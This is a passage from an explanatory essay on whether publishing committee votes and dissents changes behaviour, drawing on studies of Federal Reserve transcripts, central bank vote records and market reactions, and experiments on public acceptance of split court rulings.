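The average member made about 5.3 statements in each policy discussion, down from about 6.3, and the statements got longer. Greenspan had predicted something like this. Light editing could explain part of the drop in short remarks, but it probably doesn't explain why newcomers fell silent more than veterans did.

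The two studies disagree about whether the committee as a whole became more conformist. Meade and Stasavage found fewer objections overall, while Hansen and colleagues found no change in the average member and a small change in newcomers. The 3.5% change for newcomers is about three percentage points, or roughly one fewer objection in four years of meetings, compared with a veteran. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure in their comparison, newcomers again objected less often, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

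The evidence for a drop in dissent across the whole committee is a before-and-after comparison that the economy could have distorted, while the evidence for a drop among newcomers is an estimate inferred from topics. Both also rely on the data behind Meade's 2005 article, whose published totals she later corrected downwards. Publicity probably made some members conform slightly more.

### Did members prepare better?

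Hansen and colleagues interpret the extra numbers as a sign of preparation. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers also covered a wider range of topics after 1993 and sounded less like their colleagues, which is the opposite of what someone who only wanted to fit in would do. In the policy discussion, they covered a narrower range and moved somewhat closer to what everyone else was talking about. They seem to have become more independent when they could prepare and more cautious when they had to react.

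To test the method, the researchers pretended that the change had happened in October 1990 and ran the same comparison on the years before the real one. They found almost no effects, as they should have if the method was sound. But the estimated rise in how many numbers newcomers cited when discussing the economy was about as large as the rise after the real change, though too uncertain to count as a finding. That makes the 48% in the table less convincing. The rise in numbers cited during the policy discussion holds up better, because the estimate for the fake date was a fall.

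A speech full of figures can also come from an assistant, or from a speaker who wants to look thorough when the transcript is published five years later. To test whether newcomers were contributing more, Hansen and colleagues scored members' influence with a method similar to the one Google used to rank web pages. Members score highly if their colleagues later take up their topics, and more highly if those colleagues are influential. After publication began, newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose by 1% to 6%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

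I'd treat that conclusion as plausible rather than established.

A newcomer who repeats Greenspan's themes at one meeting will score as influential at the next if Greenspan returns to them, and newcomers were by then echoing their colleagues more. The score for influence within a single meeting mostly avoids this problem because it starts from the discussion of the economy, in which Greenspan said little. On this score, newcomers' influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7%, but their influence on Greenspan rose on only one of three measures, and only marginally. Even where influence rose, colleagues may have taken up a newcomer's topics without learning anything true about them.

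### Meetings before the meeting

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) argue in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* that publishing transcripts leads committee members to hold their real argument before the official meeting. The transcripts would then mislead researchers and everyone else. The paper's model of a three-member committee shows that it matters who is invited to the pre-meeting.

If all three members attend the private pre-meeting, the committee makes the same decision it would have made under secrecy, and publication achieves nothing. If only two attend, they decide without the third member's opinion, and the decision is typically worse than under secrecy. Outsiders can, however, see more clearly how the two members' views differ from the third's.

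The Federal Open Market Committee fits the second case. The governors work in the same buildings in Washington, while the regional presidents are spread around the country. Swank and colleagues compared the model with Meade's data and with anecdotal evidence, and judged that some of the discussion had probably moved to pre-meetings after 1993.

Hansen and colleagues doubt that private talks before meetings explain their results. The Fed closely follows the rules of the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which would prohibit a private meeting of the whole committee. Smaller conversations did take place. Laurence Meyer recalled that Greenspan called on each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But when Hansen and colleagues left out the governors and studied only the presidents, their main results got stronger, so private talks among governors can't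 be producing them.

Private talks may still have changed. Meyer joined in 1996, so we can't tell from his account whether the visits began before or after the transcripts came to light. Governors also almost stopped dissenting after December 1994, as we would expect if they were settling their differences with the chair in advance, but Greenspan's growing authority could explain this just as well.

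### Committees in the laboratory

The Fed studies can't show whether publicity made decisions worse, because nobody can say for certain which interest rate was right in 1994. Experiments can test this because the experimenter sets the right answer. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) ran committees whose members cared about looking competent. Members received private information of varying accuracy, then talked and voted under one of three levels of transparency. Transparency made them worse at pooling their information in both discussion and voting, largely as the theory predicted.

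The experiment is cleaner evidence of harm than anything from the Fed, since publicity was the only thing that differed between the committees. But it could not test the main argument for publicity, that it makes members prepare better, because they were given their information. A participant's reputation in a laboratory also lasts only about as long as the session, so the experiment is a poor guide to how members behave when their careers are at stake.

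### Names or numbers

Central banks that publish votes have had to choose whether to name the voters or give only a count, and three of them have made different choices or changed their policy. Sweden's Riksbank publishes individual votes and detailed minutes (investingLive, 2026). In his blog post *An MPC member speaking*, Michael Reddell, a former economist at New Zealand's central bank, calls the Swedish system in substance the most transparent anywhere.

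Australia chose to publish vote counts without names. In June 2025 the government and the Reserve Bank of Australia were both inclined to do so only for meetings where the board failed to reach consensus, according to The Star's *RBA leans towards publishing policy votes* (2025). The independent review behind the policy had also opposed naming members in the minutes, but wanted them to describe where members disagreed.

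Publishing a vote count without names gives members only partial anonymity. After a 6 to 3 vote, an outsider who knows nothing else can infer a one in three chance that any particular member dissented. After a 9 to 0 vote, the outsider knows how everyone voted. The people in the room know how each member voted anyway, so withholding names does not protect a member who is afraid of annoying the Governor.

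The bank has kept to the policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025) for July, when the board first published a split, attribute views to "members", as do its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026) for August 2026. Three of the nine members voted against the majority at the first opportunity, so the board wasn't hiding every disagreement. It is not known whether they would have dissented under their own names. There is also no earlier record to compare, because the board was new and had taken over setting interest rates only in April 2025, as Cole reports for Reuters.

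Of the three, only New Zealand has recently switched from publishing a vote count to publishing names. Anna Breman, who came from the Riksbank, told a parliamentary committee on her second day as Governor, in December 2025, that she would raise the idea with her colleagues "for sure", according to Central Banking's *RBNZ's Breman to discuss greater transparency with MPC*. Reddell had expected the bank's culture to make the change difficult, but the new charter took effect less than five months after Breman arrived.

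Finance minister Nicola Willis gave accountability as the reason for the new charter in Inside Government's *New Reserve Bank committee charter to increase transparency*. The charter also loosened the rules on speaking in public. Central Banking's *RBNZ rate setters ‘encouraged’ to share views under new charter* reports that members were previously "welcome" to share their views and are now "encouraged" to. In Newstalk ZB's *'Baby step'* (2026), Reddell called naming votes a "baby step", partly because the committee almost always reached consensus.

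The committee then tied 3 to 3 at its first meeting under the new rules. If being named frightened members into agreeing, splits should have become rarer. But the war in the Middle East had just pushed up prices and weakened the economy, the kind of shock that divides committees whether or not members are named, and the committee had a new Governor who favoured openness. The record under the new rules is too short to separate the effects of naming, the shock and the new Governor.

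In the first record, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand listed the three members on each side and gave each side's reasons as a group. It attributed only one argument to a single member, Carl Hansen, who thought that a rise in May would leave more room for another in July. The Bank of England goes further, requiring each of its nine members to contribute a paragraph in their own words.

Neither side seems to have suffered for it so far. Willis said the split sent "a really clear message" that the committee was accountable and transparent, interest.co.nz reports. Karen Silk, one of the three who voted to hold, said everyone on the committee was comfortable with public votes, according to a headline on interest.co.nz. Her statement is limited evidence, because a member who was uncomfortable would have had good reason not to say so.

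### What naming improves and what it harms

There is very little evidence on whether naming committee members changes how they vote, which is a separate question from whether it changes what they say in meetings. The evidence is thin because the Fed named its voters both before and after 1993, Australia has never named them, and New Zealand has named them for only a few months. The laboratory result suggests that public votes can make a committee worse at using what its members know, but no evidence from a real policy board yet confirms or contradicts it.

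The evidence on how members talk in meetings is better, though it comes mainly from one committee and 19 people. Publishing who said what made members more scripted and less inclined to question each other. This effect is large and appears even in the simplest counts, which don't depend on a topic model. Newcomers also brought more data and probably prepared more, but they conformed slightly more in the part of the meeting where they had to react to the chair. Nobody has shown that these changes made interest rate decisions better or worse.

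These findings give some support to Kevin Warsh's 2014 proposal that the Bank of England transcribe only the final meeting, where members explain their votes. Publicity seemed to help prepared statements and hurt unprepared discussion. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade told Hays that she expects Warsh, as chair of the Fed, to seek more open debate at its meetings.

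New Zealand will review its charter after twelve months. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand says the review will check whether the changes have helped people understand the committee's decisions, publicised members' individual views and improved the transmission of monetary policy. The bank does not list whether members still ask each other as many questions.

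## Do published dissents predict policy and move markets?

Traders look at split votes for clues about the next interest rate decision. A dissent can forecast that decision without affecting prices if investors already know which members disagree. Share prices can also fall after a dissent that turns out to have no bearing on the next rate.

### The skew

Economists call the usual forecasting measure the skew. It is the average of the rates that members voted for, minus the rate the committee set:

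skew = (sum of rates voted for / number of voters) − rate set

In September 2025 the Bank of England's committee voted 7 to 2 to hold its rate at 4%, while Swati Dhingra and Alan Taylor wanted 3.75%. The average vote was (7 × 4 + 2 × 3.75) / 9, or 3.944%, so the skew (the average vote minus the chosen rate) was about −5.6 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. It was negative because the dissenters wanted a lower rate. In November four members wanted a cut and the skew doubled to −11.1, but the committee held again. It cut in December, so the September skew was right about the direction of the next change, but the change came one meeting later than the skew suggested.

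Dissents in opposite directions offset each other in the skew, which is the average of voters' preferred rates minus the adopted rate. When the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a quarter point in December 2025, one dissenter wanted a half-point cut and two wanted no cut. The skew was about +2.1 basis points, the same as if only one of the twelve voters had dissented, in favor of no cut. A 2019 vote split the same way (de Chazal, 2025).

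### Forecasting the next decision

Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that the Bank of England's votes from 1997 to 2002 helped predict its next rate change, even after she controlled for market expectations, measured by interest rate futures and the gap between longer and shorter money-market rates. Market expectations also seemed to adjust after the votes were published.

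This kind of test relies on the Bank's former practice of publishing its votes about two weeks after the decision. Market rates on the day before release therefore reflected the decision but not the split. If the skew still predicts the next move after controlling for those rates, the votes must contain information that investors did not have. The test no longer works in this form because the Bank now publishes the decision and the votes together.

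Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks’ Voting Records and Future Policy*, extended the British data to early 2009 and added the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden. The skew helped predict the next change in all five countries, with controls for the previous change and for market expectations. A lone dissent at a meeting that held the rate was often a false signal, though. The researchers therefore also looked at meetings where the rate stayed the same but at least a quarter of the members dissented, and counted how often the next decision went the dissenters' way:

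| Country | Next decision went the dissenters' way |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 80% |
| Czech Republic | 71% |
| Hungary | 67% |
| Poland | 64% |
| Britain | 54% |

Britain's figure of 54% is the weakest, but it is still better than guessing at random between a rise, a cut and a hold, which would be right a third of the time. A 7 to 2 vote there wouldn't have counted, because a quarter of nine members means at least three dissenters.

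In Poland, the skew of the votes predicted the committee's next decision, and adding it to a model with market expectations raised a measure of the model's fit from 0.23 to 0.33. Investors could not have used the votes in time, because Poland published them six to twelve weeks after each meeting, when the committee had already met again. Andrei Sirchenko, who also studied Poland, found that the votes contained information missing from analysts' forecasts in Reuters surveys, and that the direction of the dissents explained the direction of the analysts' errors.

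For several years the Czech central bank published only the vote count, and the skew of the votes also helped predict policy. Horváth and colleagues conclude that a bank worried about outside pressure on its members, such as one in a monetary union, can leave out the names and still help outsiders predict policy. This doesn't show that names add nothing, because the skew is calculated without them. In 2025, investors needed the names to see that Andrew Bailey was the swing voter at the Bank of England.

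### Do dissents cause the change that follows?

Dissents might precede rate changes because they persuade other members. In their working paper, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia tested whether persuasion is needed to explain the pattern. They simulated voting records using a model in which members ignore past dissents, estimated on votes from the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank. In the published version, *Dissent in monetary policy decisions*, Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2014) report that dissents predict rate changes partly because of obstacles in how committees decide. For example, committees seek broad agreement before they change the rate.

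Suppose a committee of nine needs six votes to raise its rate, and inflation is building slowly. At one meeting three members vote for a rise and lose. Six weeks later inflation has convinced three more, and the rate goes up. The early dissents predicted the rise, but it would have happened without them. A trader could still use them to forecast the rate, but they aren't evidence that dissenting influences policy.

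At the Federal Reserve, by contrast, later decisions moved less towards dissenters' views, according to Howes and colleagues. Madeira and Madeira (2019), in *The effect of FOMC votes on financial markets*, found that Fed dissents had no clear effect on Treasury note futures prices or other measures of investors' interest rate expectations. They suggest that the chair dominates the Fed's committee more than the Governor dominates the Bank of England's, and so has less reason to accommodate a minority. Fed dissents could still help predict policy, because investors may already have expected them.

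### Share prices and Fed votes

Madeira and Madeira mainly studied share prices, using the S&P 500 index of large American companies and Fed announcements from February 1994 to January 2018. Until January 2002, the Fed published members' votes weeks after each meeting. Since March 2002, it has included them in the statement it releases after the meeting. The table shows the average change in the index from 10 minutes before each announcement to 20 minutes after it.

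| | Votes not in the statement (1994–2002) | Votes in the statement (2002–2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | +0.10% | +0.16% |
| At least one dissent | +0.16% | −0.23% |

The difference between the rows is distinguishable from chance only in the second period. In that period, shares fell after 63% of the announcements with a dissent and 39% of the unanimous ones. The gap of nearly 0.4 points is smaller than the standard deviation of the index over those half hours, which was about 0.6 to 0.7 points.

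The statement contains both the vote and the decision, so investors learn them together. Madeira and Madeira separate their effects in three ways. They look at the earlier period, when investors could not see whether the committee was split. They control for how far the rate decision surprised investors and for whether the Fed was in the middle of raising or cutting rates. They also compare the text of the statements, and find that those with dissents were about as long, and as similar to the previous statement, as unanimous ones from the same years. The gap between split and unanimous announcements remains after these checks. It also appears before the financial crisis, though only about seven announcements between 2002 and early 2007 had a dissent.

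Madeira and Madeira could not explain why shares fall after dissents. Most of the dissenters wanted higher rates, which would be bad news for shareholders, but expected rates didn't move. The market was also no more volatile after a dissent than after a unanimous vote. Averaged over all 131 later announcements, the gains after unanimous votes and the losses after dissents roughly cancel out in the half-hour window, so the averages don't show that publishing the votes lowered share prices overall. Madeira and Madeira still warn that openness may have drawbacks, and that members may hesitate to dissent if they know shares will fall.

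### Half an hour later in Frankfurt

The European Central Bank (ECB) doesn't publish votes, but the timing of its announcements makes it easier to separate the market's reaction to a decision from its reaction to news of dissent. The ECB announces its decision first, and the President holds a press conference 30 to 45 minutes later, where journalists usually ask whether the decision was unanimous.

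In *Dissent in Monetary Policy Decisions* (2025), Blot, Hubert and Labondance examined 258 of these press conferences from 1999 to 2023 and found that 60 revealed a dissent. Shares in large euro-area companies fell by about 0.2% more during those 60 than during the others, but they had not fallen when the decision came out, before anybody knew of the dissent. For 104 press conferences since 2012, the researchers used video recordings to find when the President answered the question. The fall in the half hour around that moment was similar.

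All of the effect came from meetings at which the ECB left policy unchanged. At those meetings, shares fell by 0.34% over the press conference if there was a dissent. When the ECB changed policy, a dissent made no clear difference. Blot and colleagues think investors who had hoped for action were disappointed to learn that some members were blocking it. As with the Fed, dissents had no clear effect on expected interest rates.

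They also report that dissent explains 37% of the movement in share prices during press conferences. That figure is too high to take at face value, because they calculated it from a series that counts only dissents after which shares fell, which leaves out nearly a third of the dissents since 2012.

Tillmann (2021), in *Financial markets and dissent in the ECB's Governing Council*, examines whether dissent changes the effect of a policy decision. He builds his record of dissent from ECB presidents' answers and keeps only the part that outsiders could not have forecast. Long-term interest rates moved less in response to a surprise decision when the council was divided. This may be because investors think a divided council is more likely to change its mind. The smaller response would weaken the ECB's influence on the cost of long-term borrowing.

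The weakening may be worst when a central bank is making promises about future rates. After the financial crisis, the ECB promised to keep rates low for a long time, a policy known as forward guidance. Linta (2024), in *Forward Guidance and Credibility*, finds that when the ECB President revealed a split during this period, investors expected higher rates and share prices fell, as if investors doubted the promise. Revealing a split had no such effect before forward guidance, and revealing unanimity had none in either period.

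All three studies depend on how the researchers interpreted the presidents' words, because they had no formal vote count to settle whether a meeting was unanimous. In August 2011 Jean-Claude Trichet said that the council was unanimous on interest rates but not on buying bonds. Tillmann, who studied disagreement over rates, recorded the meeting as unanimous, while Blot and colleagues recorded a dissent. Linta coded the two kinds of decision separately.

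### Did the dissenters of 2026 point the right way?

The table covers the 2026 meetings where the Fed or the Bank of England held its rate, at least one member wanted a different rate, and the next decision is known. It assumes every dissenter wanted a quarter-point change.

| Meeting | Dissenters on the rate | Skew (basis points) | Next meeting | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, January | 2 for a cut | −4.2 | Hold | Rise |
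| Bank of England, February | 4 for a cut | −11.1 | Hold | Rise |
| Fed, March | 1 for a cut | −2.1 | Hold | Rise |
| Fed, April | 1 for a cut | −2.1 | Hold | Rise |
| Bank of England, April | 1 for a rise | +2.8 | Hold | Rise |
| Bank of England, June | 2 for a rise | +5.6 | Hold | Rise |
| Bank of England, July | 3 for a rise | +8.3 | Hold | Rise |
| Fed, July | 3 for a rise | +6.3 | Rise | Rise |
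| Bank of England, September | 3 for a rise | +8.3 | Rise | Rise |

Dissenters who wanted cuts were wrong about the next change every time, and those who wanted rises were right every time. The difference is mostly due to the jump in energy prices after war broke out in the Middle East, which nobody voting for a cut in January or February could have taken into account. The nine meetings are also far from independent tests, since the four British votes for a rise came from the same three people waiting for their colleagues to agree.

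Under Horváth and colleagues' rule, four of the nine count as signals: the Bank of England's February, July and September votes and the Fed's July vote. Two of the four correctly forecast the next meeting. That is close to the old British rate, but four signals are too few to mean much.

The skew can miss dissents that help predict policy. In the Fed's April vote, it was slightly negative because Miran wanted a cut, but the next change was a rise. The three members who objected to the statement's easing bias were better forecasters, but their objections didn't affect the skew because they had voted for the same rate as the majority.

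Three members of New Zealand's rate-setting committee wanted a rise in May, and by October the rate was half a percentage point higher. Two Fed policymakers dissented in October because they wanted another rise, and the December decision will show whether policy moves their way too.

### Waller's worry

Governor Christopher Waller was relaxed about dissent in general but worried about 7 to 5 votes, which he thought one member could reverse by switching sides at the next meeting. "It doesn't give people confidence what the next vote will necessarily be," he said.

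On a full Fed committee, reversing a 7 to 5 decision would take two switched votes, because one would only produce a 6 to 6 tie. Four of the twelve votes also pass to different regional presidents each January, so a 7 to 5 vote in December is less useful for predicting the next meeting than the same vote in June.

Waller's description fits the Bank of England better. On its nine-member committee, one switch can reverse a 5 to 4 vote, as Bailey's did repeatedly. His switches changed how fast rates fell but never led to an increase. Investors also had warning. After the February vote, Bailey said that 50/50 seemed about right for the chance of a cut in March, according to Davis, who thought Catherine Mann had become a second swing voter. Davis listed the data on jobs, prices and businesses' expectations that Bailey and Mann would be watching before the meeting.

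The March decision would have been just as uncertain if the Bank had announced only that it was holding its rate, but investors would have had less reason to know it. The drawback of publishing a narrow vote with names attached is that traders study every remark by one or two members and give the others' arguments less attention than they deserve.

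## Do people trust a divided court or panel less than a united one?

Most people who aren't investors hear about split votes in the news, if at all. Research on whether a split makes people less willing to believe or obey an institution has focused on courts. In experiments, information about how the judges voted has had small and inconsistent effects on whether people accept a ruling. Governments may react more strongly, since they are slower to carry out human rights judgments that some of the judges opposed, though those judgments may simply be more controversial.

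### Why some courts publish dissents

In the early years of the United States Supreme Court, each justice wrote a separate opinion in each case. John Marshall, who became Chief Justice in 1801, replaced these with a single opinion, usually unanimous, to give a weak young court more authority. His political opponent Thomas Jefferson wanted the separate opinions back so that Congress could keep watch on individual judges. Justices could still write signed dissents, but they seldom did until 1941.

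American judges have often said that dissents damage a court. Salamone (2014) collects some of their remarks in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends. Charles Evans Hughes, writing between his two spells on the Supreme Court, also thought that dissents weaken a judgment, but he considered it worse to hide strong disagreement behind a show of unanimity. Edward White in 1895 and Stephen Breyer in 2000 both warned in dissents that division undermines confidence in the Court.

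Germany's Constitutional Court did not publish signed dissents until a law of December 1970 allowed its judges to attach separate opinions. The same law gave them a single twelve-year term, so dissenting cannot harm a judge's chances of reappointment. Gersbach and Hahn want the same safeguard for the European Central Bank.

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes neither dissents nor vote counts, and its statute requires its deliberations to stay secret. Governments choose its judges for six-year terms and can reappoint them, so the main argument for secrecy, which the European Central Bank also uses, is that a government can't punish someone for a vote it can't see. The European Court of Human Rights published dissents for decades even though its judges faced that risk when they stood for re-election. Only since 2010 have they served a single nine-year term.

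Many supreme courts in Western Europe also withhold dissents for fear that people might use them as an excuse to disobey. Norway's Supreme Court once shared this fear. For over four decades it resisted proposals in parliament to publish its judges' opinions, largely out of concern for its reputation, before giving way in 1863. About one in five of its decisions now includes a dissent.

### Doubt or a fair hearing

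People may take a dissent as a sign that the ruling is doubtful, though they could also react in the opposite way. If four of nine judges read the law differently, the answer seems to depend on who happened to be on the bench, and people who dislike it have a reason to resist. Before the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, Earl Warren negotiated a unanimous opinion among justices who had started out deeply divided, because he feared that dissents would encourage resistance.

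People may take a dissent as evidence of a fair hearing. Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people judge a result partly by whether the process was fair, and that fairness matters most to those who lost. A dissent shows the losers that at least one judge took their side seriously.

If a dissent creates doubt, it should lower acceptance of the ruling on both sides. If it reassures the losers, acceptance should rise among people who disagree with the ruling and hardly change among those who got what they wanted. The effect should also depend on how much people care about the issue (its salience). People with firm views on abortion are unlikely to change them because of a vote count, but those who have never thought about contract law will probably defer to the judges, and may then care whether the judges agree.

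### What the experiments found

In most of the experiments, researchers ask people for their opinions on a few issues, describe a court ruling (usually an invented one), and randomly vary what they say about the vote. Then they ask people whether they accept the ruling.

In 2005 Gibson, Caldeira and Spence tested this question using a dispute about Florida's ballots from the 2000 presidential election. People were about as willing to accept the outcome when the judges had split along party lines as when they had nearly all agreed. Zink, Spriggs and Scott suspected that strong feelings about the real election had hidden any effect. In their own experiment, published in 2009, political science students at the University of California, Davis, read about rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. Unanimous rulings received more support on all three issues.

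Studies disagree about whose support unanimity raised. According to Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, it raised support even among people who disagreed with the rulings. According to Salamone (2011), in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, it strengthened support only among people who already agreed. If Salamone is right, unanimity did not win over people who disagreed with a ruling, the group Warren was worried about.

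Salamone also objected to the design Zink and colleagues used. The students were not typical Americans, and Zink and colleagues changed two things at once, the size of the majority and whether the Court followed its own precedents. They also treated all split votes alike, although an 8 to 1 ruling looks much more solid than a 5 to 4 one. Salamone's experiment used a nationally representative sample of 600 Americans and four versions of each ruling: 9 to 0, 8 to 1, 5 to 4, and one that didn't mention the vote. He chose same-sex unions as an issue people cared about strongly, an employer's right to read messages on work phones as one they cared about moderately, and rules for settling contract disputes as one few people cared about.

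The table shows results for people who had opposed the ruling in advance. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share who accepted the ruling as the final word, compared with opponents who weren't told the vote.

| Ruling on | 9 to 0 | 8 to 1 | 5 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | +2.4 | −3.0 | +2.8 |
| Employee privacy | +9.1 | +13.5 | +14.1 |
| Contract disputes | +17.3 | +17.6 | +8.9 |

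For contract disputes, a large majority raised acceptance among opponents from 29% to about 46%, and one dissenter did not lower it. Only the contract row has differences too large to put down to chance. On same-sex unions, the vote split made almost no difference, as one would expect if people had already made up their minds.

Salamone's best-known claim, that dissent can make opponents more willing to accept a ruling, comes from the privacy case, where the evidence is weaker. Opponents were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a 5 to 4 ruling than one with no vote given, but each group had only about 60 or 70 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. A unanimous ruling also raised acceptance by 9 points, only 5 fewer than the 5 to 4 ruling. The claim depends on Salamone's reweighting of the groups to make them more alike in, for example, how strongly people had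 felt beforehand.

The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Salamone made 36 comparisons with the groups that weren't told the vote, covering three issues, three vote counts, supporters and opponents, and separate questions about agreeing with a ruling and accepting it. Three were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance alone. One of the three was a rise in agreement among people who already favoured the privacy ruling, which appeared only when the vote was 8 to 1. Salamone thought this might be a false positive.

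### Norway

Bentsen ran a similar experiment in late 2016 with 1,085 members of a representative Norwegian survey panel. The invented rulings concerned whether children could stay in Norway when the state deported their parents, whether employers could read messages on work phones, and whether quarrelling neighbours had to try mediation before going to court. Some people were told that the judges were unanimous, some were told that they had split 3 to 2, and the rest were told nothing about the vote.

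The 3 to 2 split raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by 9 percentage points compared with saying nothing. Acceptance of the other two rulings was about 4 points higher with the split, but these differences could be chance. No ruling lost support because of a dissent. Bentsen concludes that dissent can increase acceptance of a controversial decision by suggesting that the process was fair.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Bentsen asked people whether the decision was acceptable, but not whether they thought the process was fair. If dissents comfort the losers, the effect should have been larger among people who disagreed with the ruling, but it was about the same among those who agreed. The 9-point gain is also measured against people who weren't told the vote. Unanimity raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by 5 points, and the 4-point difference is well within the margin of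 error. All six groups who learned the vote were at least slightly more accepting than those who didn't, so people may just like hearing that judges voted.

In both experiments, people's views of the issue and of the court had much larger effects than a dissent did. When Bentsen said nothing about the vote, opponents of the asylum ruling were 53 points less likely than supporters to accept it. Opponents who held the Supreme Court in the highest regard were almost 50 points more likely to accept the ruling than opponents who held it in very low regard. The 9-point effect of a dissent is modest by comparison, and a court that the public already respects can probably publish one without losing much acceptance.

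Both experiments could also have missed small effects. In Salamone's, a difference among opponents had to reach roughly 16 points to stand out from chance. Bentsen's groups were about five times as large, but a difference still had to reach around 8 points. Neither experiment could have reliably detected a loss of 3 points of support per split ruling.

*No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) uses three experiments based on real Supreme Court cases to test whether unanimity increases the legitimacy of a ruling and of the Court. As its title suggests, the study emphasizes the limits of consensus.

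### Splits that look political

People may be reacting to what they think caused a split. In experiments in Norway and Portugal, Magalhães, Skiple and colleagues found that people thought a high court's decision was less fair when it was presented as partisan (*Beyond the Myth of Legality?*, 2023).

Americans have more reason than Norwegians to see a split vote as party politics. Presidents nominate Supreme Court justices, and journalists often report 5 to 4 votes as a contest between the nominees of the two parties. In Norway an independent board ranks the candidates, and by the time of Bentsen's study the ministry had never changed the board's order. Norwegians could therefore see a split vote as an honest difference over the law.

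According to ABA Journal's *Is the public more accepting of unanimous SCOTUS opinions?*, Chief Justice John Roberts thinks close votes make it harder for people to see the Court as non-partisan, and he told senators at his confirmation hearings that he had an obligation to try to achieve consensus. In 2013 the Court decided a larger share of its cases unanimously than at any time since 1940. The 2005 partisan-split experiment gives little support to his worry about close votes, but it concerned a disputed election, on which few people were likely to change their minds.

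### News of a split

Everyone in an experiment reads about the vote, but outside experiments a split can also affect whether people hear of the ruling at all. Salamone's dissertation analyses New York Times front pages for the Supreme Court's 1953 to 1995 terms and American newspaper editorials from 1994 to 2004. Rulings with narrower majorities were more likely to reach the front page. They also drew more editorials attacking the majority, even after he controlled for other things that make a case newsworthy.

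One example is *Kelo v. City of New London*. The US Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in 2005 that a city could take people's homes for private development. Newspapers had shown little interest beforehand, and most legal scholars had expected the city to win. Fifteen of the 23 newspapers in the data then ran editorials on the ruling, compared with an average of 2.4 for a Supreme Court ruling, and 13 of the 15 criticised the majority. A year later, voters in eight states approved limits on such seizures. By contrast, *Branch v. Smith*, a dispute over Mississippi's voting districts, got a good deal of attention when the Court heard it in 2002. After seven justices backed the result, the New York Times gave the ruling two sentences at the end of an article about another case.

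The two cases differ in more than the vote. Letting a city take people's homes for a private developer would have caused anger even after a 9 to 0 ruling, and redistricting rarely interests people outside the state involved. Salamone's wider analysis is better evidence than this comparison, though he could control only for differences he could measure.

In the book *The Limits of Legitimacy*, Zilis argues that reporters highlight dissents to make complicated legal issues simpler and more dramatic, and that this fuels public controversy over particular rulings. If so, publishing dissents could reduce support for a court even though people who read a neutral sentence about the vote hardly react. The loss would depend on how journalists covered the dissent, which the court can't control. Few journalists would cover a technical panel's report this way unless the subject was already in the news.

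### Governments that lose in court

People can say in a survey that they accept a decision without having to act on it. *The Dilemma of Dissent* (Naurin and Stiansen, 2020) instead treats credibility as compliance, looking at whether governments carried out the judgments of the Inter-American and European Courts of Human Rights.

Neither court can force a government to obey, so both rely on people inside the country, such as campaigners, opposition politicians and sympathetic officials, who can say that the law is on their side. A dissent weakens this argument and gives their opponents a counterargument. In a debate on a European ruling about British prisoners' right to vote, Lord Scott, a member of the House of Lords, noted that five of the 17 judges had dissented and said he found them far more convincing. Italy's Constitutional Court went further in 2015, holding that Italian courts must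 follow European case law only when it is settled, and listing dissenting opinions among the signs that it isn't.

The Inter-American data cover 1,272 orders, such as an instruction to pay compensation or change a law. Governments had fully complied with 55% of them. After allowing for the type of order, Naurin and Stiansen's model gives an average 24% chance of full compliance for orders with a dissent and 56% for unanimous ones. This difference doesn't appear in the raw figures because most of the split votes were about payments, which governments make much more readily than they change laws.

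That is a big gap, but only 80 of the orders had a dissent, and they came from eleven judgments. Most of the dissenters were temporary judges whom the defending government had appointed for that case. A government that strongly objects to a case may appoint a sympathetic judge and later refuse to comply, and the dissent would then be a sign of its resistance. The researchers controlled for such appointments and for other signs of resistance, such as preliminary objections. They also calculated that an unmeasured factor with a correlation of 0.15 with both dissent and compliance would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant, and they concede that such a factor is not hard to imagine.

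The European data are better, with 3,735 judgments, of which 425 had at least one dissent in the government's favour. Here the researchers measured how long governments took to comply:

| Dissent in the government's favour | Extra time to comply |
|---|---|
| At least one judge | about 5 months |
| At least one judge from another country | about 6 months |
| Three of seven judges | about 8 months |
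| Three of the six judges from other countries | about 11 months |

Governments typically took 51 months to comply, and a lone dissent added about a tenth to that. Each panel includes a judge from the country accused, who dissents more often than the others and may know how unpopular the ruling will be at home, so some of these dissents may accompany rulings that would have been slow to take effect anyway. But the delays got slightly longer when the national judges' dissents were left out, which suggests that such cases weren't the only cause. The delay also grew with the number of dissenters, as it would if their arguments were helping the government's side.

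Dissent and delay could also be linked because difficult cases both divide judges and take governments longer to resolve. The researchers allowed for the legal importance of the case and the kind of change it required, but they don't claim to have proved that dissent caused the delay. They don't recommend suppressing dissent either, because secrecy could reduce the courts' legitimacy in other ways.

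A dissent can also lead to action. When the Supreme Court ruled against Lilly Ledbetter in a sex discrimination case in 2007, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read her dissent aloud, and Congress changed the law two years later. *The dilemma of dissent*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, recounts the case and extends its argument to any agency, committee or board that claims authority from expertise. It argues that experts who can't convince each other will find it harder to convince outsiders, but that they may need dissent to find the best answer. The post offers no test of this for bodies other than courts.

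### Scientists who disagree and scientists who are unsure

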